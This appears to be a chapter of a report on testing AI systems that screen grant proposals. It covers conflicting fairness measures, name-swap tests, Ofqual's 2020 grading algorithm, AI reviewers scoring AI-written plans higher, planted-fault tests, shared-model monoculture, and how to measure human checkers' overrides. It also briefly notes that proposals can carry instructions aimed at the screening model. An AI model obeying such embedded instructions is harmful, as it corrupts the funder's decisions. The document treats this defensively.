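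The largest part of the gap arises at the NIH's early sorting step, the stage most like AI triage. Reviewers give each application a preliminary score, and the panel does not discuss roughly the worse-scoring half unless a member asks it to. Prakash, Lee and Erosheva (2026), in *Causal decomposition of Black-white disparities in NIH’s selection of proposals*, found that 56.4 per cent of white applicants and 43.9 per cent of Black applicants in their 2014 to 2016 data got a discussion. They estimate that equal preliminary scores would remove this difference in discussion rates, and that equalising career stage, degree or the institution's level of funding would not. The estimate rests on assumptions that nobody can test directly, and it does not explain why the scores differ. But a model trained to predict those scores would almost certainly learn the gap.

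### Three measures of fairness that conflict

A funder can compare two groups in at least three ways:

- **Equal false-rejection rates.** The system rejects the same share of fundable applications in each group, so recall is equal.
- **Equal selection rates.** The system lets through the same share of all applications in each group.
- **Calibration within groups.** The model's probabilities are accurate for each group separately, not just for all applicants together.

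A system usually can't satisfy all three when the groups have different base rates. Suppose a model gives every application either a 60 per cent or a 10 per cent chance of being fundable, and it is calibrated in both groups. Groups A and B each submit 100 applications. In group A, 60 get the high score, so 40 are fundable (36 with high scores and 4 with low ones). In group B, 20 get the high score, so 20 are fundable (12 with high scores and 8 with low ones).

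The first row of the table shows the results if the funder rejects every low-scoring application. In the other rows, the funder equalises one of the rates by sending some of group B's low-scoring applications, chosen at random, to reviewers.

| Policy | Let through (A / B) | Fundable applications rejected (A / B) | Precision (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same threshold for both | 60 / 20 | 10% / 40% | 60% / 60% |
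| Equal selection rates | 60 / 60 | 10% / 20% | 60% / 27% |
| Equal false-rejection rates | 60 / 80 | 10% / 10% | 60% / 22.5% |

With a single threshold, a good applicant in group B is four times as likely to be rejected as one in group A, even though the probabilities are correct for both groups.

Two papers showed that this problem is general. Both were prompted by a dispute over software that predicted whether American defendants would reoffend. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that a calibrated model can't give both groups' good cases the same average score and also give both groups' bad cases the same average score, unless the groups' base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. In the example, fundable applications have an average score of 55 per cent in group A and 40 per cent in group B.

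Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, reached a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. In grant terms, with *b* as the base rate, her formula is:

share of unfundable applications let through = *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

If precision is 60 per cent and recall is 90 per cent in both groups, the system lets through 40 per cent of unfundable applications in a group where 40 per cent of applications are fundable, but only 15 per cent in a group where 20 per cent are fundable. Because the groups differ in their share of fundable applications, equal precision and recall make their false positive rates unequal.

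The decision-maker has to choose which measure matters most, because further data analysis can't settle that question. For automatic rejection, equal false-rejection rates seem the best main test, because the harm falls on good applicants whose proposals nobody reads. Calibration within groups matters too, since the funder's threshold rule depends on it. Comparing selection rates is more useful for detecting possible problems than for setting a target, because equal rates can hide bias. Suppose biased hiring means that only very strong women apply, so that 30 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men are fundable. A funder that chooses 20 of each has equal selection rates but has rejected at least ten good women. In *We found no gender differences in research funding rates*, Traag gives this kind of masking as a reason not to treat RoRI's result as proof that funding is free of bias.

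False-rejection rates are unreliable when the labels are wrong. If past panels wrongly marked good applications from group B as unfundable, a model's rejection of them is not counted as an error, and the group's base rate looks lower than it is. Selection rates don't depend on labels, so a funder should also report those and have new readers review the applications behind any large gap.

Funders can often avoid this conflict at triage. In the example, every low-scoring application has a 10 per cent chance of being fundable. That is just above the 9.1 per cent threshold for a funder that considers one false rejection as bad as 10 needless reviews. Such a funder should therefore review all the low-scoring applications in both groups, so that none is wrongly rejected at this stage. This solution is not available when the number of awards is fixed, because giving an award to one group means taking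 it from the other.

### Changing only the name

In a *paired test*, the funder copies a proposal, changes only one marker in the copy, such as the applicant's name or institution, and has the model score both versions. Any consistent difference in scores must come from the marker. The test needs no correct answers, so it avoids the problem of biased labels.

The average difference in score matters less than how often the change moves a proposal across the threshold. Suppose a funder tests 300 proposals under two names. Twelve fail only under the first name, and three fail only under the second. If the name had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5 per cent of the time, so the funder should take the result seriously. The funder should also score identical copies to see how many proposals cross the threshold by chance.

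Some markers need extra care. To test the effect of an applicant's first language, someone has to rewrite a proposal in the style of a non-native speaker, and an expert has to confirm that the science is unchanged. Institution can be a legitimate consideration, because many funders ask reviewers whether the applicant has suitable facilities, so the funder should decide in advance how much it may count.

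The NIH experiment ran a version of this test on human reviewers. Three reviewers scored each application in its original form, and three others scored a copy with the applicant's identity removed. In the main comparison, removing identities made white applicants' scores slightly worse (from 3.89 to 4.05, where 1 is best) and left Black applicants' scores almost unchanged (from 4.13 to 4.17). This roughly halved the gap, but the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that well-known applicants may have lost the benefit of their reputation, or that their proposals made less sense without the names. Staff took two to eight hours to redact each application, whereas swapping a name in a test of an AI model takes seconds. Even after redaction, reviewers could name the applicant or research group about 22 per cent of the time.

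Researchers have run many such tests on language models, though more often with CVs and papers than with grant proposals. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes, 2025) varied the author names and affiliations on economics papers and collected 27,090 evaluations from a language model. The model distinguished better papers from worse ones, but it favoured prominent institutions, men and famous economists.

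Tests on job applications have produced a different pattern. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, but scored Black men lower. The differences could change the chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that simple instructions to avoid bias worked in a test without realistic details, such as a company description and a demand to pick only the top candidates. When these details were added, interview rates favoured women and Black candidates by up to 12 per cent.

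These studies disagree on which sex benefits, and they used models that developers have since replaced, so a funder can't use them to predict how its own system will behave. Karvonen and Marks's result also suggests that a paired test has to use the exact prompt, criteria and cutoff the funder plans to use. The 2026 test of language models on the Swedish fellowship applications might have helped here, but Sandström and Thelwall removed personal details and did not report results by sex.

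A model can pass every paired test and still treat groups differently, because topic, method and writing style remain in the text. The American health software that underestimated Black patients' needs did not use race as an input. *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review* (Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider, 2025) reports a small gender gap, mainly in the life sciences, in the Villum Experiment, a Danish grant scheme in which reviewers don't know who the applicants are. Paired tests also can't isolate novelty, because changing how novel a proposal is changes the proposal itself. For these cases the funder has to use recall by group.

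### When a group is too small to test

Suppose a test includes 12 fundable applications from one group and the model rejects 3 of them. The group's false-rejection rate is 25 per cent, against 10 per cent overall, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 57 per cent. The model may be rejecting the group's fundable applications less often than average, or it may be rejecting more than half of them.

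Even if the true rate were 10 per cent, three or more false rejections out of 12 would occur about 11 per cent of the time. A funder that tested ten such groups would have a 69 per cent chance of seeing at least one result this bad by luck alone. If there were no false rejections among the 12, the true rate could still be as high as 26 per cent.

To measure a rate of about 25 per cent to within 10 percentage points, the funder needs roughly 72 fundable applications from the group. If one application in ten is fundable, the group would have to submit about 720. Most funders will never receive that many from, say, Black early-career chemists in one call.

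The cheapest way to get more data on small groups is to combine several years of old calls, provided the criteria have stayed similar. Funders that use the same model could also pool their results. When a funder pays people to reread old applications, it can have them read all of those from small groups and only a sample of the rest. Paired tests also provide more data, since the funder can put a name associated with a small group on as many proposals as it likes.

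If the interval is still wide, the funder should say so. Reporting "We found no significant difference" for the 12 applications above would be true but very misleading. The funder should authorise automatic rejection only if the upper end of the interval is tolerable. Otherwise, people should keep reading the applications that the model would reject. The funder could limit this human check to an untested field or type of proposal. Limiting it by ethnicity or sex would be much more awkward, because the funder would have to use those characteristics to decide how to treat each applicant.

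Exempting small groups can also create a new unfairness, as happened in England in 2020.

### England's 2020 exam grades

When the pandemic forced the government to cancel school exams, the regulator, Ofqual, had to find another way to produce grades, including the A-level grades that universities use to choose students. Ofqual asked teachers to estimate each pupil's grade and rank the pupils in each subject. The estimates were generous overall, so Ofqual used an algorithm to keep results in line with earlier years.

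For each subject in each school, the algorithm started with the distribution of grades that pupils had achieved from 2017 to 2019. It adjusted this distribution if the 2020 pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors. It then assigned grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. If the distribution allowed three top grades in a class of 30, the three highest-ranked pupils got them. In a large class, the teacher's estimate of a pupil's grade had no effect.

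Ofqual tested the algorithm on 2019 pupils, whose real results it knew. The algorithm got about 60 per cent of A-level grades exactly right, and a much lower share in some small subjects. These figures overstate its accuracy, because Ofqual had no teacher rankings for 2019 and used the pupils' actual exam marks to rank them. But exam grades are also imperfect, and Ofqual's earlier research suggested that in some essay subjects pupils had little more than an even chance of getting the grade a senior examiner would have given.

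Unlike exam-marking errors, which can affect any pupil, the algorithm's errors fell predictably on strong pupils at schools with weak past results, because it allotted few or no top grades to schools that had rarely produced them.

Ofqual checked for unfairness by comparing the gaps in results between groups of pupils, such as boys and girls or richer and poorer pupils, with the gaps in previous years. The gaps were similar, and Ofqual reported finding no evidence of bias. But the algorithm was designed to reproduce each school's past results, so the national gaps were unlikely to change much. The check could not detect harm to outstanding pupils at poorly performing schools because it did not treat them as a group.

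Ofqual treated small classes differently because a few past pupils are a poor guide to the next ones. It used teachers' estimates for groups of about five or fewer, and combined the estimates with the algorithm's results for groups of up to about 15. This was statistically sensible, but the estimates were generous and small classes are more common in private schools. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points in private schools, 2 points in comprehensive schools and 0.3 points in sixth-form and further education colleges.

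Ofqual published the A-level results on 13 August 2020. About 39 per cent of grades were lower than the teachers' estimates, and pupils protested. On 17 August the government and Ofqual abandoned the algorithm's grades and gave each pupil the teacher's estimate, unless the algorithm's grade was higher.

The closest equivalent in grant review is an excellent proposal from a department that has rarely won a grant. To test how the model treats such proposals, a funder can take the fifth of institutions with the least past funding, find their old applications that reviewers considered fundable, and count how many the model would have rejected.

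## Test whether the score holds when applicants, text and model change

A funder can run all of these tests on old applications, but it will use the model on new ones. By then, applicants may have learned what earns a high score, and more of them may be writing with AI. The developer may have updated the model, or the funder's staff may have changed the *prompt*, the instructions given to the model with each proposal. Any of these changes can alter who gets rejected, and the model's test score on old applications won't reflect that.

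Once applicants know which keywords the Indian programme's filter looks for, they can add them without changing the project. If the funder then raises the threshold to keep rejecting the same share, it will mainly reject people who never heard about the keywords. Submitted text can also contain instructions aimed at the model, and the funder must test whether the system resists them.

### AI-written proposals

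Many test files come from before applicants had AI tools. The Swedish fellowship applications date from 1994, and the "la Caixa" trial took place in 2022.

Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, studied what has changed since then at the NIH and the US National Science Foundation (NSF). They analysed about 5,700 confidential submissions from two universities, including unfunded ones, and the public abstracts of about 131,000 awards. To detect AI writing, they compared the wording of abstracts from 2021 with that of versions rewritten by an OpenAI model, then used the differences to estimate what share of the sentences in each later abstract AI had altered. That share rose sharply from 2023. Abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no AI writing and another with roughly 10 to 15 per cent.

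Abstracts with more AI writing were more like the work that the same agency had funded the year before. Among awards, an increase in AI use from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about 5 percentile points at the NSF and 4 at the NIH. The comparison was between proposals by the same researcher, so it doesn't just show that less original people use AI. But researchers may use AI more often for their routine projects, which would produce the same pattern.

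At the NIH, the same difference in AI use was associated with a chance of funding about 4 percentage points higher. Qian and colleagues found no significant link at the NSF. They measured only traces of AI use in abstracts, so they can't show that AI writing caused the extra success. The result is still a concern for any funder that trains a model on its past awards, because the model would probably favour proposals that resemble those awards, and AI writing seems to increase the resemblance without improving the research.

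Funders can't easily identify AI-written proposals. The NSF, for example, encourages applicants to disclose AI use but doesn't require it, according to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026).

### AI reviewers preferred AI-written plans

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, a study led from the Kavli IPMU, a physics institute at the University of Tokyo, tested whether AI reviewers favour AI writing. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues started with eight research projects devised by experts. For each project, a researcher in the field wrote a one-page plan without AI, and ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each wrote one from the same title, background and goal. All 32 plans followed the same template, and ChatGPT corrected spelling and grammar in the human ones.

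Four scientists and two AI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, then scored the plans from 1 to 5 on structure, methods, resources and feasibility, without being told who had written them.

| Reviewer | Average score for AI-written plans | Average score for human-written plans |
|---|---|---|
| Four scientists | 3.51 | 3.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.47 | 3.59 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 4.41 | 3.47 |

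The AI reviewers agreed with the scientists about the human-written plans but scored the AI-written ones almost a point higher. The gap was largest for clarity and structure, where AI-written plans got close to full marks, and smallest for the choice of methods. Neither AI reviewer favoured text from its own developer.

With a gap this large, if Claude's scores followed a bell curve, more than four-fifths of the AI-written plans would meet a pass mark of 4, but only about a quarter of the human-written ones would. With the scientists' scores, roughly a fifth of each would pass.

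The experiment was small, and its one-page plans were much shorter than real proposals. The four scientists had also co-written the study, and they often disagreed with one another. The scoring guide rewarded neat phases and lists of tools, so the AI reviewers may have just applied it more literally. Still, the AI reviewers preferred the AI-written plans in all eight projects, while the scientists preferred the human-written plan in five. Whatever the cause, a good researcher who writes without AI could fall below the funding threshold because other applicants used it. A test on the 1994 applications could not reveal this problem, since people wrote all of them.

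### Planted faults

A funder can also test a model by deliberately damaging good proposals and checking whether it detects the damage. Because the funder knows exactly what is wrong with each proposal, the test doesn't rely on old panel decisions.

Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, did this with six real proposals to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. They created 42 faults of six kinds, such as inflating a budget, squeezing a timetable, removing key staff or deleting the explanation of a method. A small OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, reviewed the damaged proposals in three ways:

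- It read the whole proposal at once.
- It reviewed four groups of sections separately.
- It played five reviewers with different priorities, who ranked each other's reviews before a chair combined them. The researchers called this a council.

Three other AI models judged whether each review had identified the fault. Two of them agreed with a person on every case in a sample of 50. The table gives the share of reviews that clearly identified the fault, calculated from the published counts.

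| Kind of fault | Whole proposal | Section by section | Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the call | 35% | 53% | 32% |
| Funding | 26% | 36% | 25% |
| Timeline | 21% | 27% | 14% |
| Impact | 4% | 30% | 4% |
| Team's competence | 7% | 11% | 7% |
| Clarity | 1% | 15% | 2% |

With half marks for partial answers, the overall detection rate was 21.2 per cent. The row with the highest rate is the least useful, because the researchers planted those faults in the funding call and did not change the proposal. They suspect that the model's training data included many such calls, which helped it detect unusual ones. It almost never detected missing explanations, probably because language models are good at filling in gaps.

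A model that misses serious faults can still be unsafe for automatic rejection, even though missing a fault leads to a false acceptance, which does little harm at triage. The model has to rank some proposals at the bottom, and if serious faults have little effect on its scores, other factors must determine which ones end up there.

Some of the variation in scores was due to chance. Thorne and colleagues reran the reviews and calculated how much of it came from real differences between versions of the proposals. The share was 50 per cent for the section-by-section method, 14 per cent for the whole-proposal method and 11 per cent for the council, which also used the most computing. With the whole-proposal method, repeat scores for the same text had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points on a six-point scale. At that spread, a proposal that should pass by 0.3 points would fail about 37 per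 cent of the time on a single run. Averaging ten runs would cut this to about one in seven, but it wouldn't correct for faults the model misses every time.

This study used only six proposals, all from computer scientists at one university, and a model much weaker than the best now available. The design partly explains the low reliability, since every version was a copy of one of the six proposals and the real differences were small. Nobody gave the damaged proposals to human reviewers, who might also have ignored an unexplained acronym. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how a current model would do, but a funder can repeat the method with its own files.

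### When the model or the prompt changes

In the same study, the section-by-section method gave scores about 1.2 points lower than the other two methods, even though all three used the same model. A funder that switched to it and kept the same pass mark would reject far more applications.

Much smaller shifts can matter too, because models tend to bunch their scores together. If scores followed a bell curve as narrow as Gemma's in the British engineering call (average 4.70, standard deviation 0.29), a threshold of 4.4 would reject about 15 per cent of applications. If an update lowered every score by 0.3, the same threshold would reject half. Rejecting a fixed share of applications from the bottom of the ranking would avoid this problem, but an update can also change the ranking.

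A new version of a model can introduce new biases. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested ten language models on simulated hiring decisions, comparing each model before and after *post-training*, the stage that teaches it to follow instructions. After post-training, the models were 3.6 per cent less likely to choose older applicants, and the shift appeared in eight of the ten. They also became better at matching applicants' skills to the job, so a funder that checked only accuracy would have seen only an improvement. Post-training is a bigger step than most updates, but the result shows why a funder should retest a changed model's results for each group as well as its overall score.

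The size of the preference for AI writing also differs between models. In the Kavli IPMU experiment, an older and smaller Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, scored AI-written plans about 0.5 points higher than human-written ones, compared with 0.9 for Opus 4.8. The models that wrote the plans were already out of date when Liu and colleagues submitted their paper, about a year after the project began. If a funder runs one call a year, both the models applicants write with and the model that scores their applications could easily be new each time.

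### When many funders use the same model

Human panels make different mistakes, so an applicant whom one panel misjudges has a second chance with another. That chance may disappear if several funders use the same model.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use the term *algorithmic monoculture* for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. They proved that this can make decisions worse overall even when the algorithm is more accurate for each user alone. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, gave the harm to individuals a name, *outcome homogenisation*, and a measure:

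homogenisation = share of people rejected by everyone / share expected if decisions were independent

Suppose a fundable proposal goes to three funders, and each funder's model wrongly rejects 20 per cent of fundable proposals. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three reject it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent.

| How the errors are related | Rejected by each funder | Rejected by all three | Homogenisation |
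|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 200 | 8 | 1 |
| All three always reject the same 100, and their other errors are independent | 200 | about 101 | about 13 |
| All three use the same model | 200 | 200 | 25 |

Recall is 80 per cent in every row, so no funder could detect the difference by testing its own system. The middle row shows that the models can cause most of the harm without being identical.

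The best real-world evidence comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4 million applications that passed through pymetrics, which screens job applicants using online games and built models for 156 employers. Of the people who applied for ten positions, the models rejected 4 per cent from all ten, more than independent decisions would produce. In a simulation, applicants had to make 25 applications to reduce their risk of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

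The researchers contrast this with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American firms, where the rejections were consistent with each firm deciding independently. But those applications were made to be about equally appealing, whereas some real applicants are weaker than others, and any sensible employer would reject them more often. This weakens the comparison, because some of the extra rejections at pymetrics may have been correct.

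Choosing a different vendor may not help much. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In a simulated job market, 20 firms each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent if the firms' choices had been independent (0.75 to the power of 20). However, all the firms were filling the same job, so some of this agreement may have been justified. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google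 models on 568 forecasting questions.

Post-training may be part of the reason. Bone and colleagues found that all ten models without post-training rejected the same 5.6 per cent of applicants, while all ten with it rejected the same 17.3 per cent.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that critics exaggerate the harm of selectors sharing a model. Suppose two funders have one award each and three people apply to both. If the funders share a model that ranks the applicants A, B, C, the first funds A, the second funds B, and C gets nothing. If the funders rank them differently, one person still gets nothing. With a fixed number of awards, a shared model doesn't increase the number of people who miss out.

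This is correct, so a funder shouldn't expect more losers in total just because other funders use the same model. But the same people may lose year after year. Hedden and Raghavan also accept that a shared algorithm loses the benefit of combining different opinions, and that it tends to favour familiar candidates over uncertain ones. Both objections seem more serious for research than for most hiring, because funders are supposed to back some ideas whose value nobody can yet judge.

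### Five tests to run

Scoring a few hundred old applications ten times each, with the same model and prompt, shows how many pass on some runs and fail on others. If many do, the options are to average the scores from several runs or send those applications to reviewers.

**Harmless rewording.** A person or an AI model should rewrite applications without changing the research, and an expert should check that nothing important has changed. The test should include AI rewrites of applications that people wrote alone. Evaluators should then count how many applications cross the threshold, as in the test of name changes. If polishing the prose gets many rejected applications accepted, the model is partly selecting for writing style.

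**Planted faults.** In this test, evaluators damage good applications in ways that reviewers for this call would consider fatal, such as removing the only person who can run the equipment. They also give some of the damaged copies to human reviewers, to get a human detection rate for comparison. The model's score should fall by more than it usually varies between runs. A review that mentions the fault but gives the same score as before is no use for rejecting applications.

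**The newest call.** The funder should withhold applications from the most recent call from the developer until the model, prompt and threshold are final, because they are the best available sample of how people write now. Suppose recall was 90 per cent on a large set of older applications, but the model lets through only 80 of the 100 applications that human reviewers considered fundable in the newest call. That drop is too large to blame on chance, and the funder should use the newer figure.

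The funder can also run applications the model wrongly rejected through the systems other funders use. If those systems reject most of them too, the applicants have little chance of being accepted elsewhere.

The organisation using the system should test it again whenever the model, the prompt or the way of splitting up the proposal changes. It should record the exact version of the model and ask the vendor for a contract that forbids unannounced updates. After each change, it should rerun the old test applications and list every one whose outcome changes, because two versions can both have 90 per cent recall and reject different people. If the developer used those applications to adjust the new version, the organisation should measure recall again on applications that the new version hasn't seen. Until the results are in, the authorisation should cover only the version that passed.

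## Measure what human reviewers add when they can overrule the model

Those tests score the model alone. Many funders will want a person to check its rejections, and will present that person as the safeguard. An *override* is a person's reversal of the model's output in a particular case. Overrides can save good applications, but a funder has to measure whether they do, just as it has to measure the model's performance.

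### Screening at the "la Caixa" Foundation

The "la Caixa" Foundation has published more about such a check than most funders. It screens proposals with three small language models pretrained on biomedical text, two of which are versions of the same model. According to Carbonell Cortés and colleagues, developers trained them on the full text of past proposals and the scores, from 1 to 8, that peer reviewers had given. The models received no personal details. Each model sorts proposals into three classes, the lowest of which, in 2023, was for expected scores below 5.54. A proposal goes to the two human checkers only if all three models put it in the lowest class, but because the models were trained on the same files, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent assessments.

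Two people then read each flagged proposal quickly. They have sat on the programme's selection committees, so they know what usually wins. The Foundation tells them to reinstate a proposal if they have a reasonable doubt, and it takes only one of them to do so. They can't reject anything the models let through.

| Round | Proposals screened | Flagged | Reinstated | Rejected | Share of flagged proposals reinstated |
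|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86 | 26% |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 | 36% |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 | 38% |
| 2026 | 800 | not published | not published | 78 | unknown |

For 2025, the "la Caixa" Foundation's *Results of the Call* confirms 714 submissions, 76 rejections, 638 proposals reviewed and 34 funded. The figures of 122 and 46 come from a *Nature* report excerpted in Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, and their difference matches the official count of 76 rejections. For 2026, the foundation's *Results of the Call* lists 78 rejections, one withdrawal after a flag, 721 proposals reviewed and 32 funded.

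### What the 38 per cent shows

The 2025 rate is good evidence that the checkers don't simply approve whatever the models propose. But the rate is for pairs of checkers. If the two checkers' doubts were independent, each overruled the models only about 21 per cent of the time.

A checker who reinstates a proposal is only expressing a doubt, so the 38 per cent reinstatement rate doesn't show how often the models were wrong about the proposals they flagged. It also doesn't show whether the checkers picked the right 46, or whether the 76 rejections were correct. The published results don't separate the 46 from the other 592 proposals that went to review, so the 46 could have produced several of the 34 awards or none.

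The 2022 and 2023 rounds give some idea of what the checkers add. They reinstated 65 proposals, of which one reached interview and none won funding. About 80 proposals reach interview each year, so 65 average proposals would have produced about ten interviews. The reinstated proposals were clearly weaker than average, and the models were mostly right to flag them.

Reinstating the proposals may still have been sensible. With no awards among 65, the true chance of an award could be as high as 4.5 per cent. At that rate, reinstatement would be worthwhile if losing a winner were worse than about 21 needless reviews. Awards are also a strict test, since many fundable proposals don't win. A fairer measure would be how many reinstated proposals scored above 5.54 in expert review, and so were misclassified by the models' own standard. The Foundation could publish that number with little extra work,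 because every reinstated proposal already gets at least three expert reviews.

The 2022 trial provides the best evidence of the checkers' mistakes, because every proposal in it also went through normal review. Both checkers agreed to discard the only flagged proposal that later won funding, so judged by awards alone, the check rescued nothing. The Foundation had also given the checkers 13 unflagged proposals, and told them that it had mixed some in. They discarded one of those, and it also won funding. One flagged winner is far too few to estimate how often checkers miss good work, but its success is hard to reconcile with what the Foundation's Inés Bouzón-Arnáiz told *Nature*: "We are taking away proposals that have no chance of being finally selected."

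Over 2025 and 2026, counting the withdrawal, the final rejection rate at screening was also slightly higher for proposals led by women (11.5 per cent, or 77 of 667) than for those led by men (9.0 per cent, or 75 of 837). Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. If the Foundation published flags and reinstatements by sex, outsiders could see whether the gap, if it is real, comes from the models or from the checkers.

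### A missed rescue now costs more

The "la Caixa" Foundation's *Rules for participation CaixaResearch Health Call 2025* let researchers whose proposals failed the screening apply again the next year. Under the Foundation's *CaixaResearch Health Call* (2026), which covers the 2027 round, anyone who led a proposal that the screening rejected in 2026 may not lead one in 2027, and the same will apply to those rejected in 2027. An applicant who is wrongly rejected therefore now loses two rounds. That is a reason for checkers to reinstate proposals more readily than they did in 2025, and for the Foundation to test how many good proposals they miss.

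When checkers fail to rescue a good proposal, the mistake can also affect later models. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues explain that, as the system develops, its examples of the bottom group will include past rejections, which have no review scores, as well as low-scoring proposals. If two checkers wrongly confirm the rejection of an unusual project, the next version may learn that such projects belong at the bottom. If it does, it will flag more of them, and each confirmed rejection will look like further evidence that the model was right.

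### Why an override rate is ambiguous

Suppose three funders each have a model that flags 100 applications:

| | Fundable applications among the 100 | Reinstated | Fundable ones reinstated | Fundable ones lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, attentive checkers | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Poor model, inattentive checkers | 25 | 5 | 1 | 24 |
| Good model, checkers who pick at random | 4 | 38 | 2 | 2 |

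The first two funders both have an override rate of 5 per cent, but one loses no good applications at this stage and the other loses 24. A vendor could present that rate as proof of an accurate model in both cases. The third funder's checkers did no better than chance, although their override rate of 38 per cent could be mistaken for vigilance.

The second funder's problem may be *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output when one's own judgement or evidence should have led one to differ. It may also be simple haste. Either way, two other figures are more useful than the override rate:

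- The *rescue rate* is the share of wrongly flagged applications that the checkers reinstate. It is 100 per cent for the first funder, 4 per cent for the second and 50 per cent for the third.
- The precision of the overrides is the share of reinstated applications that were fundable. Here it is 80, 20 and about 5 per cent.

A funder needs both figures, because checkers who reinstated everything would have a perfect rescue rate. Checkers who pick at random will, on average, reinstate the same share of good applications as of the whole pile. So if checkers reinstate 38 per cent of the pile, a rescue rate near 38 per cent means their judgement adds nothing beyond chance.

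### How to test the checkers

Precision is easy to measure because reinstated applications go on to full review anyway. The funder only has to mark them in its records and hide the mark from reviewers, who might otherwise score them lower. Assigning flagged applications to checkers at random also helps. If one checker's reinstated applications then do much better than another's, the difference comes from the checkers rather than the applications.

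The rescue rate is harder to measure, because it depends on applications that nobody reads in full after the checkers confirm the rejection. Auditing those rejections will help, but if the model is good, the audit may find only a handful of fundable applications. Planting applications of known quality in the pile is faster. The checkers should know that the funder does this, but not which applications it planted.

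The Foundation's 13 unflagged proposals were a small version of this test. Planting proposals that the model let through harms nobody, because they get a full review whatever the checkers decide, but these are probably the easy cases. The best proposals to plant are old applications that experts rated highly but the model would have rejected, because the check exists to catch such mistakes. If the checkers reinstate 14 of 20, their rescue rate is 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 46 to 88 per cent. That would be respectable, and clearly better than chance, for checkers who reinstate 38 per cent of all the proposals they see.

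The planted applications shouldn't be too common. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people looking for objects in cluttered images missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Reading proposals is a different task, but checkers could easily miss good applications more often when they are rare. A better model would then cause its checkers to miss a larger share of them, because it would leave so few in the pile to keep the checkers alert.

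Finally, a funder can have reviewers record a verdict before seeing the model's output and let them revise it afterward. Suppose they do this for 200 applications and change 30 verdicts, 22 from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right. The changes show that they paid attention to the output, but seeing it left them with 14 fewer correct verdicts.

The "la Caixa" checkers asked whether the Foundation might stop telling them that the models had flagged the proposals they were reading. The Foundation replied that they would then need to review each proposal in full, because a quick reading for reasonable doubt only makes sense if they know about the flag. That is a fair reason not to hide every flag, but a funder could hide them for a random sample of applications and compare the verdicts.

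### Evidence that people defer to the model

Governments have relied heavily on human checks without testing them. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies. He concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies require, and that requiring it makes faulty algorithms seem acceptable. He proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm, then show evidence that its oversight works. Much of his evidence comes from courts, policing and welfare, so it doesn't prove that experts will fail at reading grant proposals, but it does put the burden of proof on a funder that claims they'll succeed.

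The closest experiment to grant screening took place at MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that funds social ventures through competitions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, in which 228 people made 3,002 screening decisions on 48 entries to a health competition. Some worked alone, while others saw a pass or fail recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4, with or without written reasons.

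People who saw the model's recommendations were 19 percentage points more likely to make the same decision as the model. The effect was strongest for recommendations to reject, where it does the most harm in a triage system. Adding written reasons made people follow the recommendations more often, but judged against in-depth expert evaluations, their decisions were no better than those of people who saw only the recommendations. The reasons may also have led them to reject more of the promising entries.

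In the experiment, both groups that had AI advice made better decisions than the people working alone, but most of that benefit could have come from the model, with the people contributing little. In *The Future of Grant-Making*, MIT Solve's own summary of the early findings, Wagh and Hanna report that inexperienced reviewers became more consistent with AI support and that reviews didn't get much faster. Consistency is weak evidence of quality here, since people who all copy the same model will agree even when it is wrong.

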